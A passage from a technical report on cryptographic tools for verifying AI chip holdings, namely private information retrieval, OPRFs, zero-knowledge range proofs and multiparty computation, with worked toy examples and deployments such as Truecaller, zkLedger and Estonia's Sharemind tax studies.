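PIR hides the client's query from the server but doesn't protect the records. The server can read the database it holds, and the client receives the neighbouring records in the same column along with the one it requested. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues cited this one-sided protection and the amount of data that single-server schemes had to send as reasons for not using PIR.

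### PIR on the telephone

Apple's Live Caller ID Lookup, introduced with iOS 18, uses PIR to screen phone calls. When an unknown number calls, the iPhone queries a company's server to find out who the caller is and whether to block the call. MacRumors' *Truecaller iOS Update Rolls Out Real-Time Caller ID Support* (2025) reports that Truecaller, a popular caller-identification app, adopted the feature in January 2025.

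Alnaqah (2025), in *How We Made Truecaller Finally Work on iPhone*, explains how Truecaller looks up a phone number without learning it. Truecaller divides its database into shards and each shard into buckets, and a fixed rule assigns each number to one bucket. The phone sends the shard's identifier unencrypted, along with an encrypted row of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the bucket it needs. Truecaller therefore learns the shard, but not the bucket or the number. Small shards would reveal too much about the number, and large ones would slow the search. For every call, the phone sends both a blocking query and an identity query, so the server cannot infer the user's preferences from which queries it receives.

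Alnaqah calls an answer in under 100 milliseconds "a realistic goal" if the server keeps its shards in memory. This is a target rather than a measurement, but Truecaller already runs PIR commercially for a task that must finish while the phone is ringing. Apple's *Verify identity and establish trust* now offers developers PIR for filtering web addresses.

Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi write in *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* that the underlying encryption should also withstand quantum computers. The OPRF equations above would not, because a large quantum computer could work out b from a single exchange and then test serial numbers against a stored copy of the list. Past questions would stay hidden, because H(x)ᵃ is consistent with every serial number.

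### One query on 10 million chips

SimplePIR's main inconvenience is the size of its hint, which later schemes eliminate. For a 32-gigabyte database, the hint is 724 megabytes, whereas *YPIR* (Menon and Wu) reaches nearly the same speed with no advance download, at 2.5 megabytes per query. *InsPIRe* (Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting YPIR's traffic by up to half and raising throughput by up to 25%. In 2026 the largest gains came from hardware that multiplies many small numbers at once, as AI chips do. *From Lattices to Tensor Cores* (Sabhnani and Wu, 2026) moved the work to a GPU, and Kim adapted the scheme to the matrix units inside recent Intel processors.

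| Scheme | Hardware | Database | Server time per query | Data per query | Advance download | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePIR | 1 core | 1 GB | about 100 ms | 242 KB | 121 MB | Henzinger and colleagues |
| InsPIRe | 1 core | 1 GB | 315 ms | 488 KB | none | Kim |
| SandwichPIR | 1 GPU | 4 GB | 8.2 ms | 688 KB | none | Sabhnani and Wu |
| AltoPIR | 16 cores | 1 GB | 13.9 ms | 304 KB | none | Kim |

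Record sizes vary between the schemes, and Kim's comparison comes from the developer of the scheme it ranks first on processors. Specialised chips may increase throughput further. *IVE* (2025) proposes one and claims up to 1,275 times the throughput of earlier PIR hardware.

A registry of 10 million 100-byte records occupies 1 gigabyte. At SimplePIR's 10 gigabytes a second, one core would answer a query in 0.1 seconds. The GPU in Sabhnani and Wu's test processed 488 gigabytes a second, so it would take about 2 milliseconds. The true figure would be somewhat higher because part of the work does not shrink with the database.

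An officer in the field would wait longer for the network than for the processing. Kim assumes a mobile connection that uploads at 14.68 megabits a second, downloads at 112, and takes 23 milliseconds for a round trip. AltoPIR's 192-kilobyte query would take about 105 milliseconds to upload, and its 112-kilobyte response would take 8 milliseconds to download. With the round trip and 14 milliseconds of processing, the officer would wait about 0.15 seconds.

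The volume of queries also wouldn't be a problem. If inspectors checked every chip once a month, the server would receive about four queries a second. AltoPIR answers 2,013 a second on one 16-core processor by handling many clients' queries in a single pass over the database. Sabhnani and Wu put the computing cost of a GPU service for 8 gigabytes of Wikipedia text at $0.20 per million queries.

These estimates need adjusting because Kim's test database has records of 32 kilobytes, over 300 times the size of a chip's entry. The registry could use a public hash of the serial number to assign about 250 chips to each 32-kilobyte slot, leaving some space because the slots fill unevenly. The officer could then find the right slot from the serial number, without knowing the chip's position in the database. This arrangement would expand the database to about 1.3 gigabytes and add roughly a third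 to the scanning work. But every answer would contain about 249 records that the officer had not asked for.

Encrypting each record under its OPRF output would make those extra records unreadable. Google combines the two methods in a system it calls Private Set Membership. As Google's *Private Set Membership* explains, Google scrambles every item on its list with a secret key and sorts the results into buckets. A device obtains the scrambled form of its own item by blinding, sends an encrypted request for the right bucket, and looks for a match itself. Google (2021) claims that devices learn only the result of the membership check. SecurityWeek reported that Chrome OS, Google's laptop operating system, had used the method since version 94. Chrome OS uses it when a device enrols, to check the device's details against Google's hidden list. This is the closest deployed precedent for checking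 a chip, although Google said at the time that general use by devices was still some way off.

A registry built this way could keep the OPRF key on one machine and the encrypted records on another. An intruder who took over the record server could not read the records. An intruder who could also make the key machine answer 1,000 queries a second would still have to guess serial numbers, and 10 billion guesses would take 116 days. With the tamper-resistant device described earlier, the same rate exposed the whole registry in under three hours. The advantage disappears if the intruder already has the serial numbers from a manufacturer's shipping list.

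### Who may ask, and how often

Password services can answer queries from anyone, because a stranger gains little from the answers. Thomas and colleagues require that guessing passwords through their service be no easier than guessing them on the account's own website, and they treat one second of computation per guess as enough. Chip registries need stricter rules. With PIR alone, a client could request all 40,000 slots and copy the entire registry, and a server like Kim's could answer that many queries in under half a minute. With an OPRF, every guess must go through the list holder, which can then enforce a limit on queries. At 1,000 queries a day, trying 10 billion serial numbers would take about 27,000 years.

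A smuggler with 500 diverted chips, however, doesn't need to guess serial numbers. They can read them off the chips, submit 500 ordinary queries to find out which ones the regulator has flagged, and sell the rest openly. If each query required a one-second hash, this would take about eight minutes longer. The list holder can't recognise the pattern from the contents of the queries, because the protocol hides them. It therefore has to limit who may submit queries, for example to customs officers and licensed dealers, and how many each may submit.

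Apple's system shows how to enforce such a limit without identifying the asker. *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* explains that Apple's server first confirms that a person is a registered user, then issues digital tokens through a protocol called Privacy Pass. Each query uses up one token. The server can tell that the token is genuine and unused, but not who received it. Two relays run by different organisations remove the phone's network address. A regulator could similarly issue each inspector 200 tokens a month. But if a corrupt dealer sold its tokens to a smuggler, the regulator could not trace them, so it might prefer to hide the serial number and record who is asking.

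The regulator also doesn't learn when a check finds a match. In Password Checkup, the person who receives the warning benefits from changing the password. But a buyer who learns that a chip is listed as missing may just decline to buy it, and the regulator would never hear that the chip had turned up. The regulator could require officers and dealers to report every match, but the protocol wouldn't show whether they had.

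## How can an owner prove how many chips it holds without listing them?

Suppose an owner has 50,000 chips and permission to hold 60,000. If it has already committed to its records, it can use a zero-knowledge proof to show the regulator that its total is within the limit without revealing the total or the list. Checking serial numbers one at a time cannot establish whether an owner is within its limit.

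*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives three properties that such a proof must have. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Without it, a law-abiding owner would come under suspicion. Soundness stops a lying prover, so a failure there would let an owner with 70,000 chips pass with a false count. Zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets, and without it the proof would leak the inventory.

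### Adding numbers that the regulator cannot see

Pedersen commitments, which have the form c = gᵐhʳ, can do something that hash-based commitments cannot. Multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden values, because the exponents add:

gᵃhʳ × gᵇhˢ = gᵃ⁺ᵇhʳ⁺ˢ

The toy group from the OPRF example can show this. It uses multiplication modulo 23, and its exponents wrap around at 11. Let g = 2 and h = 3. Suppose an owner has three data centres with 20,000, 10,000 and 20,000 chips, which it records as 2, 1 and 2 in units of 10,000.

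| Site | Count | Random number | Commitment (modulo 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2² × 3³ = 16 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 2¹ × 3⁵ = 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2² × 3⁴ = 2 |
| All three | 5 | 12 | 16 × 3 × 2 = 4 |

Sites A and C hold the same number of chips, but their commitments differ because the owner chose different random numbers. The regulator multiplies the three commitments and gets 4. The owner then reveals the total count, 5, and the sum of the random numbers, 12. The regulator calculates 2⁵ × 3¹² and also gets 4. It now knows the total but not how the owner divides its chips among the sites.

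With numbers this small, the owner could cheat by noticing that 3 equals 2⁸ modulo 23 and using this to open the 4 as a total of 2. In a group large enough for real use, no existing computer could find the corresponding exponent.

The same method works for limits on computing power, such as the threshold in the November export rule. Raising a commitment to a power multiplies the hidden count by the exponent, so the regulator can weight each chip model's count by its performance rating before adding the counts together.

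### Showing that the total is under the limit

Opening the total reveals more than the regulator needs to know. The regulator can instead calculate a commitment to the owner's headroom, which is the limit minus the total. The limit is 6 units, so the regulator divides 2⁶, or 64, by the combined commitment of 4 and gets 16, which is a commitment to 6 − 5, or 1. The owner then has to show that this hidden headroom is not negative.

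Arithmetic that wraps around has no negative numbers. An owner with 70,000 chips would have a headroom of −1, which is the same as 10 in this group. The owner must therefore show that its headroom lies in a short range, here 0 to 7. This range excludes 8, 9 and 10, which represent an excess of three, two and one units.

A range proof does this by splitting the number into binary digits. Three digits cover the numbers from 0 to 7, and the headroom of 1 is 001. The owner commits to each digit, starting with the lowest, and sends the commitments 3, 9 and 4. The digits are worth 1, 2 and 4, so the regulator checks that 3 × 9² × 4⁴ equals 16 modulo 23, which it does. The owner must still prove that each commitment hides a 0 or a 1, without showing which.

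A commitment to 0 is a power of h alone, so the owner can prove that a digit is 0 by proving it knows the exponent. The middle commitment, 9, is 3². Using Claus-Peter Schnorr's method, the owner can prove in three messages that it knows the exponent, 2.

1. The owner picks a random number u and sends a = hᵘ. If u is 4, then a is 12.
2. The regulator sends a random challenge e, such as 3.
3. The owner replies with z = u + e × 2, which is 10. The regulator checks that hᶻ equals a × 9ᵉ. Both are 8.

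An owner that does not know the exponent can prepare an answer to only one challenge, so it would pass the check one time in 11 in this example and about one time in 2²⁵⁶ in a real group. The messages do not reveal the exponent, because anyone who knew the challenge e in advance could produce equally convincing messages without knowing the exponent, by picking z first and calculating a = hᶻ/9ᵉ.

The owner uses this kind of fake to hide whether a digit is 0 or 1. It runs two proofs for each digit, one that the digit is 0 and one that it is 1. The owner may choose the challenge for one proof, but the two challenges must add up to the regulator's challenge. It therefore fakes the false proof and has to answer the true one honestly. The regulator cannot tell which proof is fake.

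The owner can produce the proof without a live exchange. It calculates the challenge by hashing the statement together with its first message, so it cannot know the challenge until it has fixed that message. This step, called the Fiat–Shamir transformation, turns the proof into a file that anyone can check later.

The count at each site needs a range proof too. Otherwise an owner with 80,000 chips could invent a fourth site with −20,000 chips and bring its total down to the limit. Sixteen binary digits cover a headroom of up to 65,535, enough for a limit of 60,000.

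### Permitted countries and prohibited lists

The either-or proof also works for more than two possibilities. To show that all its chips are in permitted countries, an owner commits to a country code for each site and proves that the code equals one on the permitted list. With 30 permitted countries, the owner fakes 29 proofs and answers one honestly. The combined proof contains about 60 numbers of 32 bytes each, or roughly 2 kilobytes per site. Chips at the same site share its country, so they don't need separate proofs.

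Proving that no chip is on a prohibited list takes more work. A chip with hidden serial number s is off the list if s − y is nonzero for every prohibited number y. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard way to prove that a hidden value X is not zero. The prover supplies a second hidden value H and proves that X × H = 1, which is impossible if X is zero. Comparing 50,000 chips with 20,000 prohibited numbers would take a billion subtractions. If the list is in numerical order, the owner can instead prove that each serial number falls between two neighbouring entries, which takes two range proofs per chip plus a proof that the entries are neighbours.

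The owner has to see the list to build either proof. This works for a published list of sanctioned customers but not for the secret list of missing chips, which would still need the blinded lookups described in the previous section.

Statements like these mix hashes, comparisons and sums. Developers usually write them as a circuit, which is a long list of additions and multiplications. They then pass the circuit to a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a proof system that produces a short proof for any circuit. Some SNARKs need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates the public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroys those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Other SNARKs avoid the setup, but their proofs are slower to check.

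### An audit of hidden transactions

The nearest tested system for auditing totals comes from banking. *zkLedger* (Narula, Vasquez and Virza, 2018) describes a prototype that lets an auditor obtain a bank's total holdings from a ledger whose transactions the auditor cannot read. The prototype avoids SNARKs that need a trusted setup, partly because banks in different countries might not agree on who should run the setup. Russia, for instance, might not trust the Federal Reserve. Rival governments sharing a chip registry would have the same problem, which the Pedersen commitments and range proofs above avoid because they need no trusted setup.

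The ledger is a table with one row per transaction and one column per bank. If a bank transfers 100 shares, its column receives a commitment to −100, the recipient's column a commitment to 100, and every other column a commitment to 0. The sender picks random numbers for the row's commitments that add up to zero. The commitments then multiply to 1 if the amounts balance, so anyone can check that the transfer created no shares. To find out how much a bank holds, the auditor multiplies the commitments in its column, and the bank proves what total the product contains. The bank cannot leave out a transaction, because every transaction has an entry in every column. Narula and colleagues call this completeness, a different sense of the word from the one above.

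In the test, an audit of a ledger with 100,000 transactions and four banks took less than 10 milliseconds if the auditor had kept running totals, and 3.5 seconds if it processed the whole ledger. Recording a transaction takes more resources, because each bank's entry is about 4.8 kilobytes, most of it for the range proof. In the illustrative registry, with 200 owners, the record of each chip transfer would be almost a megabyte and take about 1.6 seconds to create at the prototype's speed. This would be acceptable for data-centre chips, which companies buy in bulk and resell far less often than banks trade securities.

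Two features of the ledger suit chips less well. New assets are issued publicly, so if the manufacturer acted as issuer, everyone would see its first sale to each owner. The guarantee that a bank cannot hide anything also depends on the assets existing only on the ledger, whereas a chip can be physically moved without anyone recording it.

### What proofs of reserves left out

Cryptocurrency exchanges have had to prove totals to sceptical customers for over a decade. An exchange holds its customers' coins in a few pooled accounts, so customers cannot see whether it has enough to repay everyone. In 2011 Mt. Gox, an early exchange that became the largest, moved more than 420,000 bitcoin in one transaction to show that it controlled them. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) explains that this exposed the size of its business and its internal accounts. The transaction also did not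 show how much Mt. Gox owed. An exchange that owes 150 coins can still prove that it has 100, so proving solvency requires a proof of liabilities as well. Mt. Gox later collapsed after losing over $450 million of its customers' assets.

Some exchanges used outside auditors, and Kraken and OKCoin also let customers check that the auditor's data included their accounts. Provisions replaces the auditor with three proofs.

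To prove its assets, the exchange mixes its own Bitcoin addresses into a large set of others. It commits to the full balance of each address it controls and to zero for the rest, and proves that it knows the secret key for every address whose balance it counts. To prove its liabilities, it commits to every customer's balance with a range proof, which stops it from offsetting real debts with invented customers who have negative balances. It then proves that its total assets minus its total liabilities equal zero or, if it has a surplus, a small positive number. The prototype handled 2 million customers in a few hours on one server and produced a proof of less than 20 gigabytes. A customer could check their own entry in under 10 milliseconds.

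An exchange wants its assets to look large and its liabilities to look small. A chip total is more like the liabilities, because an owner close to its limit wants the total to look small. An owner with 70,000 chips could cheat by leaving 10,000 off its list and giving a valid proof that the remaining 60,000 are within the limit.

Provisions relies on customers to catch omissions, because the exchange cannot predict who will check. If an exchange leaves out F of its U customers and A customers check at random, the chance that nobody notices is at most (1 − F/U)ᴬ. For chips, the companies that sold them can do the checking. Suppose an owner leaves 500 of its 50,000 chips off the list, and the manufacturer picks serial numbers at random from its own sales records and asks the owner to prove that each one is included. The chance that the manufacturer misses the omission is 37% after 100 checks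 and 0.7% after 500. No number of these checks would catch a chip that appears in nobody else's records.

In Provisions, a customer's complaint about a missing balance is hard to settle, because the customer has no cryptographic evidence and someone with a grudge can make a false claim. Disputes over chip sales are easier to settle, because a manufacturer with a delivery receipt signed by the buyer could prove that the buyer had the chip, at least on the day of delivery.

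### Borrowed chips and one-time tags

The owner's motive reverses if the regulator is looking for diversion and asks whether the owner still has the 50,000 chips it bought. An owner that has secretly resold 500 of them wants its count to look high, and could make up the difference with serial numbers borrowed from another owner. Dagher and colleagues foresaw the same problem among exchanges, which could all count the same coins.

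They propose a one-time tag to expose exchanges that count the same address. Every Bitcoin address has a secret key x and a public key gˣ. For each address it counts, the exchange also publishes a tag wˣ, where w is another public number, and proves that it used the same x. Two exchanges that count the same address publish the same tag, but an outsider cannot tell from the tag which address it belongs to. Chaliasos and colleagues describe similar tags, called nullifiers, which the anonymous cryptocurrency payment service Tornado Cash uses to stop people from withdrawing the same deposit twice.

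A chip's serial number is too easy to guess to serve as x. A secret key built into each chip could be used instead. Alternatively, an independent key holder could run an OPRF on each serial number, and the output would serve as the tag. Two owners that submitted the same serial number would then get the same tag. Each owner would also have to prove that the blinded number it submitted came from a record it had committed to, because otherwise it could submit an invented number.

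Tags work only if everyone reports their holdings as of the same moment. Otherwise, exchanges could move coins between one proof and the next, so Dagher and colleagues tie all the proofs to the same block of Bitcoin's ledger. Chip owners would also have to report as of a shared moment, and they would need a rule for counting chips in transit.

The tags also reveal how many addresses an exchange controls. For a chip owner, one tag per chip would reveal the total that the range proof was meant to hide. As with the Merkle trees, the owner could pad its list with dummy records, which here would count as zero. In Provisions, the tags make the proof of assets about 80% longer and slower to produce. A repeated tag shows that two owners have claimed the same chip, but an inspector would still have to find out which of them, if either, has it.

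### What a proof over 50,000 chips would cost

The amount of computation depends mainly on whether each chip needs its own proof. If the owner commits to one count per site, it needs only a few range proofs, which take milliseconds. If it commits to each chip separately, it has to prove that every record counts as either 0 (a dummy) or 1 (a chip). If the records also contain hidden performance ratings, each rating needs a full range proof.

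| Proof | Time to create | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range proof on the total | 4.7 ms | 4 KB | Measured by Narula and colleagues on 12 cores |
| A 0-or-1 proof for each of 50,000 chips | about 20 seconds | 8 MB | Proof length from Dagher and colleagues, with an assumed 10,000 exponentiations a second on one core |
| A 40-digit range proof for each of 50,000 chips | about 4 minutes | 197 MB | Narula and colleagues' figures, multiplied by 50,000 |
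| A 51-digit range proof for each of 50,000 chips | a few minutes | under 500 MB | Dagher and colleagues' result for 2 million customers, divided by 40 |

The measurements date from 2015 and 2018, so current hardware should be faster. Narula and colleagues expected a newer method, Bulletproofs, to make range proofs much smaller.

Even on the old figures, the regulator could check a 40-digit range proof for each of the registry's 10 million chips in just under ten hours on one 12-core machine. This would cost about $6 at an assumed five cents per core-hour. The proofs would fill 39 gigabytes. Computing cost is therefore not a serious objection to a monthly proof of every owner's total, though writing and auditing the software would cost far more.

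Zero-knowledge proofs have a reputation for needing too much computation in AI because people usually want them for a much larger task than counting chips. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, call such methods "egregiously expensive in the context of AI". They are discussing claims about how developers train and use models, and note that blockchain applications have vastly less data to verify. If 50,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a month of training takes about 10²⁶ operations, and a proof of training has to account for all of them. The 0-or-1 proofs in the table need about 200,000 exponentiations. Balan and colleagues report that proofs of training have become feasible, but in March 2025 they knew of no system that could verify the whole process from raw data to a model's output.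 A regulator therefore can't assume that proving what an owner's chips are computing is practical just because proving how many it has is.

### Software that accepts false proofs

A proof system with a sound design can still accept false statements because of a programming error. Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and several projects' bug trackers, covering 2018 to 2024. The collection shows where developers make mistakes, but not how common flaws are, because it leaves out systems in which nobody found or reported any.

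One frequent mistake is an under-constrained circuit. The developer has to write code that calculates the hidden values and also state every equation those values must satisfy. If an equation is missing, honest owners' proofs still work and ordinary tests pass, but a dishonest owner can substitute other values. Suppose the developer of the range proof forgot to require that each digit be 0 or 1. The owner with 70,000 chips and a headroom of −1 could then commit to −1 as the lowest digit and 0 for the other two. The digits would still add up to the headroom, so the regulator would accept the proof.

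Solana, a large public blockchain, had a different kind of flaw twice in 2025, both times in its ZK ElGamal Proof program, which checks proofs about encrypted account balances. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* on the first flaw reports that a security researcher showed on 16 April how to construct false proofs that the program would accept, although the program had already been audited. Most of the network had installed a patch by 18 April. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on the second flaw describes a similar report on 10 June. Engineers disabled confidential transfers the next day and the whole proof program on 19 June.

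Both flaws came from the Fiat–Shamir step, where the program left part of the proof out of the hash. The equivalent mistake in Schnorr's method would be to leave out the first message, a. The owner could then learn the challenge before choosing a, and so make fake proofs that always pass. The Solana Foundation knows of no attack that used either flaw, and hardly anyone was using confidential transfers at the time. zkSecurity, an auditing firm, reviewed the system for four weeks from September and found no serious vulnerabilities. The feature returned in June 2026 after just over a year offline, according to Solana Compass' *Confidential Transfers Return to Solana Mainnet After Year Long Security Pause*.

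A chip regulator might not notice such an attack, because a forged proof looks like a genuine one and the regulator never sees the total. It would need a second check that doesn't rely on the same software, such as opening the records of a few randomly chosen sites. If a flaw were found, the commitments would remain valid, so the regulator could make every owner prove its past totals again with corrected software. It would also need another way to enforce the limits in the meantime, which would have lasted a year in Solana's case.

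## How can several record holders find missing chips without sharing their records?

Suppose an exporter's records list 1,000 chips shipped to a data centre abroad, and the data centre's records list 940 received. The regulator wants the serial numbers of the 60 chips that left but did not arrive. Neither firm wants to hand over its full list, because that would expose its trading partners and growth rate. An owner's proof about its own total doesn't help, because the gap appears only when somebody compares the two lists.

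Record holders can compare their records using secure multiparty computation (MPC), which lets them calculate a result jointly while keeping their inputs private. Private set intersection (PSI) is a specialised form of MPC that matches two lists. PSI is the simpler way to match serial numbers, but most of the evidence from government data comes from general MPC.

### Subtracting two hidden numbers

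Additive secret sharing splits a number into random pieces that add up to it. Suppose the regulator, a trade association and an audit office each run a server, and the two firms want the servers to calculate how many chips are missing. All arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 10,000.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum (modulo 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | 7,312 | 4,905 | 8,783 | 1,000 |
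| Chips received | 2,650 | 6,118 | 2,172 | 940 |
| Difference | 4,662 | 8,787 | 6,611 | 60 |

The exporter picks its first two pieces at random and chooses the third so that the sum is 21,000, which wraps around to 1,000. The data centre splits its own number in the same way. Each server receives one piece from each firm, subtracts one from the other and publishes the result. The three results add up to 60. Server 2 received 4,905 and 6,118, which are consistent with any totals. This would still be true if it also obtained Server 1's pieces.

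### Why multiplication and comparison take longer

The servers can add and subtract without contacting each other, but they can't multiply that way. Suppose they need to multiply a hidden number of chips, x, by a hidden performance rating, y. Each number is split into three pieces, so the product has nine terms. Server 1 can calculate x₁y₁ by itself, but x₁y₂ combines pieces held by two servers.

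In one solution, the servers refresh the pieces with new random numbers, and each server passes a copy of its pieces to the next. Server 1 now has the first and third pieces of both numbers and calculates x₁y₁ + x₁y₃ + x₃y₁. The other two servers calculate the remaining six terms. For example, a count of 3 could be split modulo 100 into 44, 38 and 21, and a rating of 4 into 59, 12 and 33. The servers would then get 87, 26 and 99, which add up to 212, or 12 modulo 100.

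Every multiplication therefore requires some communication between the servers. Comparing two hidden numbers to find the larger requires more, because the servers have to work through the binary digits with a series of multiplications, some of which must wait for earlier ones to finish. The servers can run a million comparisons at the same time, but that does not shorten the wait. *Sharemind*, Siim's presentation on the MPC system of that name, gives a round trip of 133 milliseconds between servers in the western United States and Europe. At that speed, 1,000 successive round trips would take over two minutes.

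The cost depends heavily on the type of calculation. In *How to study price fluctuations in a privacy-preserving way*, Cybernetica, the Estonian company that develops Sharemind, describes running a statistical model of price changes on 7,654 rows of data. The run took 22 minutes and cost $165 in bandwidth, about five times as much as a run on half the data.

Practical systems find matching serial numbers by scrambling each one under a secret key and then looking for identical results. This avoids having to test every possible pair. The servers could test each pair by subtracting and multiplying, as in the simple calculation on encrypted passwords, but comparing 1,000 shipped chips with 940 received would take 940,000 multiplications. Comparing two lists of a million chips would take a trillion.

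### Matching two lists with PSI

The oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) that let a customs officer check one chip can also match whole lists. The data centre scrambles its 940 serial numbers with its secret key. The exporter blinds its 1,000 serial numbers, has the data centre scramble them, and compares the two sets to find the 60 missing chips. But the exporter may have diverted those chips itself, so the regulator should not have to rely on the exporter's report.

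If both firms have a key, they can send the comparison to the regulator instead. H is the same public hash function used to look up a single chip.

1. The exporter chooses a secret key a, and the data centre chooses a secret key b.
2. The exporter numbers its rows and sends H(x)ᵃ for each shipped chip x to the data centre. The data centre raises each value to the power b and forwards H(x)ᵃᵇ, with the row numbers, to the regulator.
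3. The data centre sends H(y)ᵇ for each received chip y to the exporter. The exporter raises these to the power a, shuffles them and forwards them to the regulator.
4. The regulator looks for rows in the exporter's list that have no partner. It finds 60 and asks the exporter for the serial numbers in those rows.

A chip on both lists produces the same value by either route. In the earlier toy example, with a = 4 and b = 5, the exporter's route turns 3 into 12 and then 18, while the data centre's route turns 3 into 13 and then 18.

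The regulator learns the lengths of both lists and which of the exporter's rows match, but it sees serial numbers only for the 60 that do not. It can't recover the other serial numbers by guessing because it has neither key. If the exporter has already committed to its list, the regulator can check that the 60 serial numbers are the ones the exporter declared. To reveal only the number of missing chips, the data centre would shuffle the exporter's rows and remove the row numbers in step 2.

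In this example each firm performs 1,940 exponentiations, which takes about 0.2 seconds at the rate of 10,000 a second assumed earlier. With a million chips on each list, we estimate that the simple protocol above would take each firm about 200 seconds on one processor core, and the four transfers would total 128 megabytes. Newer protocols should be faster because they use exponentiations only in a short preparatory phase, then use operations that need less computation for each item.

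Statistical offices have some experience with PSI. The *UN PET Guide* (2023) includes a case in which Statistics Netherlands used PSI to measure the effectiveness of an eHealth service. However, the closest precedent for a diversion check used general MPC.

### Buyers' and sellers' invoices in Estonia

Value-added tax (VAT) fraud often involves a company that does not declare its sales to other companies. The tax authority can detect this by comparing the seller's invoices with the buyers'. Estonia's Tax and Customs Board estimated in 2013 that it was losing more than €220 million a year in unpaid VAT. About 9,700 companies were under suspicion, and checking one year of their risky transactions with its existing methods would have taken 11 years.

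The government proposed that companies report their invoices every month for each partner with which they traded more than €1,000. The Estonian Traders Association objected to the paperwork and to the "super database" that would result. The tax board had high staff turnover, and a departing official could copy the data and use it in a later business career. In December 2013 the president refused to sign the law. He argued that an unproven hope of collecting more tax could not justify a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets.

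*How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype meant to answer that objection. All the researchers worked at Cybernetica, which had also won the contract to build the ordinary, unencrypted system. In the prototype, each company's computer splits every invoice into three pieces and sends them to servers run by the tax board, the Traders Association and a state registry centre under the Ministry of Justice. The tax board receives only risk scores, then requests detailed records from companies that score badly.

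The prototype ran three tests. The main one compared the total that company A said it had sold to company B with the total that B said it had bought from A, and flagged B if its figure was higher. Another flagged a company if its listed invoices made up too small a share of the total sales on its main tax return, for example under 30%. The last marked the trading partners of a flagged company as potentially risky too.

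According to the tax board, 80,000 companies would submit 50 million transactions a month. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that the prototype could process a month's data in ten days on about €20,000 of hardware. This was a large extrapolation, because they had tested it on generated data for at most 2,000 companies. Their technical report, *Turvalist ühisarvutust kasutava käibemaksudeklaratsioonide riskianalüüsi süsteemi prototüüp* (2014), estimates that processing would take a week on larger servers with faster connections, and describes such a system as "several times more expensive" than an unencrypted one.

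The tax board accepted that the security was better than existing technology could provide, and it was not very worried about the price of the hardware. It was more concerned about speed, since it was processing VAT returns in three days. Its risk analysts also objected that their methods would no longer be secret. Every host has to know which calculation its server is running, so the tax board would have had to agree its fraud tests with the Traders Association. The board's director general liked the idea of being more open with taxpayers but said it would require major changes to how the board analysed risk.

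By then the political pressure had eased. Parliament passed an amended law in May 2014 that gave companies more time to adapt, and the president signed it. The tax board went ahead with the unencrypted system and agreed to consider MPC for future projects.

Cybernetica later solved most of the speed problem. Siim reports that an improved version processed 100 million transactions from 80,000 companies on rented cloud servers in 2 hours 48 minutes, for $126. Splitting the servers between two European regions raised the time to 5 hours 5 minutes and the cost to $223. All the servers belonged to one cloud provider, but a real deployment would need three independent providers. The largest test across the Atlantic failed for technical reasons, and the team could not afford to repeat it.

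A chip registry would be a smaller job than any of these runs. The smallest covered 25 million transactions, two and a half times the number of chips in the illustrative registry, and took 39 minutes. However, the prototype compared totals for each pair of companies, not individual invoices. A data centre that diverted 60 chips and reported 60 others in their place would pass a comparison of totals, so a diversion check has to match serial numbers.

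The faster version also revealed how many trading partners each company had, on the assumption that nobody could identify a company from that number. That assumption is more plausible for 80,000 companies than for 200 chip owners, where one owner might be the only one with exactly nine suppliers. Siim's team also tested a slower version that does not rely on it.

The analysts' objection also applies here. Simply comparing two lists reveals little, but a regulator that also scores companies on suspicious patterns would have to disclose those patterns to the other hosts, who might represent the industry it monitors.

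### Linking ten million tax records

Another Estonian project used Sharemind on real data. Universities suspected that computing students were dropping out because companies hired them too early. Testing this meant linking the education ministry's records with individual tax records, which are secret by law. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians linked 623,361 education records with about 10.5 million tax records. The three Sharemind hosts were the state information systems authority, the finance ministry's IT centre and Cybernetica.

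To group each person's records, the servers first shuffled the rows so that nobody could trace them back to the original tables. They then jointly encrypted the identity numbers and compared the encrypted values openly. The servers could see how many records each person had, but not whose they were. The same approach would work for serial numbers from many firms.

Processing took about 385 hours, or 16 days. Joining the education table to the tax table took only 4 hours 15 minutes, although earlier steps had already condensed both tables. Most of the time went on combining monthly payments and aligning salaries with years of study. A chip registry needs little of that work because each chip has one current record. According to Siim, Cybernetica later cut a 345-hour run to 5 hours in the laboratory, mainly by doing more of the work in parallel.

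The organisational work took longer than the calculation. The finance ministry's IT centre received the source code in November 2014, and the real data arrived in March 2015. The centre reviewed the code but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so it relied on peer review by researchers. Estonia's data protection authority concluded that the study did not involve processing personal data and needed no permit. The education ministry still sent the tax board a readable list of students' identity numbers, without using MPC, so that the calculation would not have to include every taxpayer.

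The statisticians ran a parallel study with conventional anonymisation, which left out anyone whose combination of attributes was shared by fewer than three people. That study lost 10% to 30% of the sample, while MPC kept everyone, including the unusual cases. Diverted chips would be unusual cases too, so a diversion check could not use a method that discards them.

### Adding up wages in Boston

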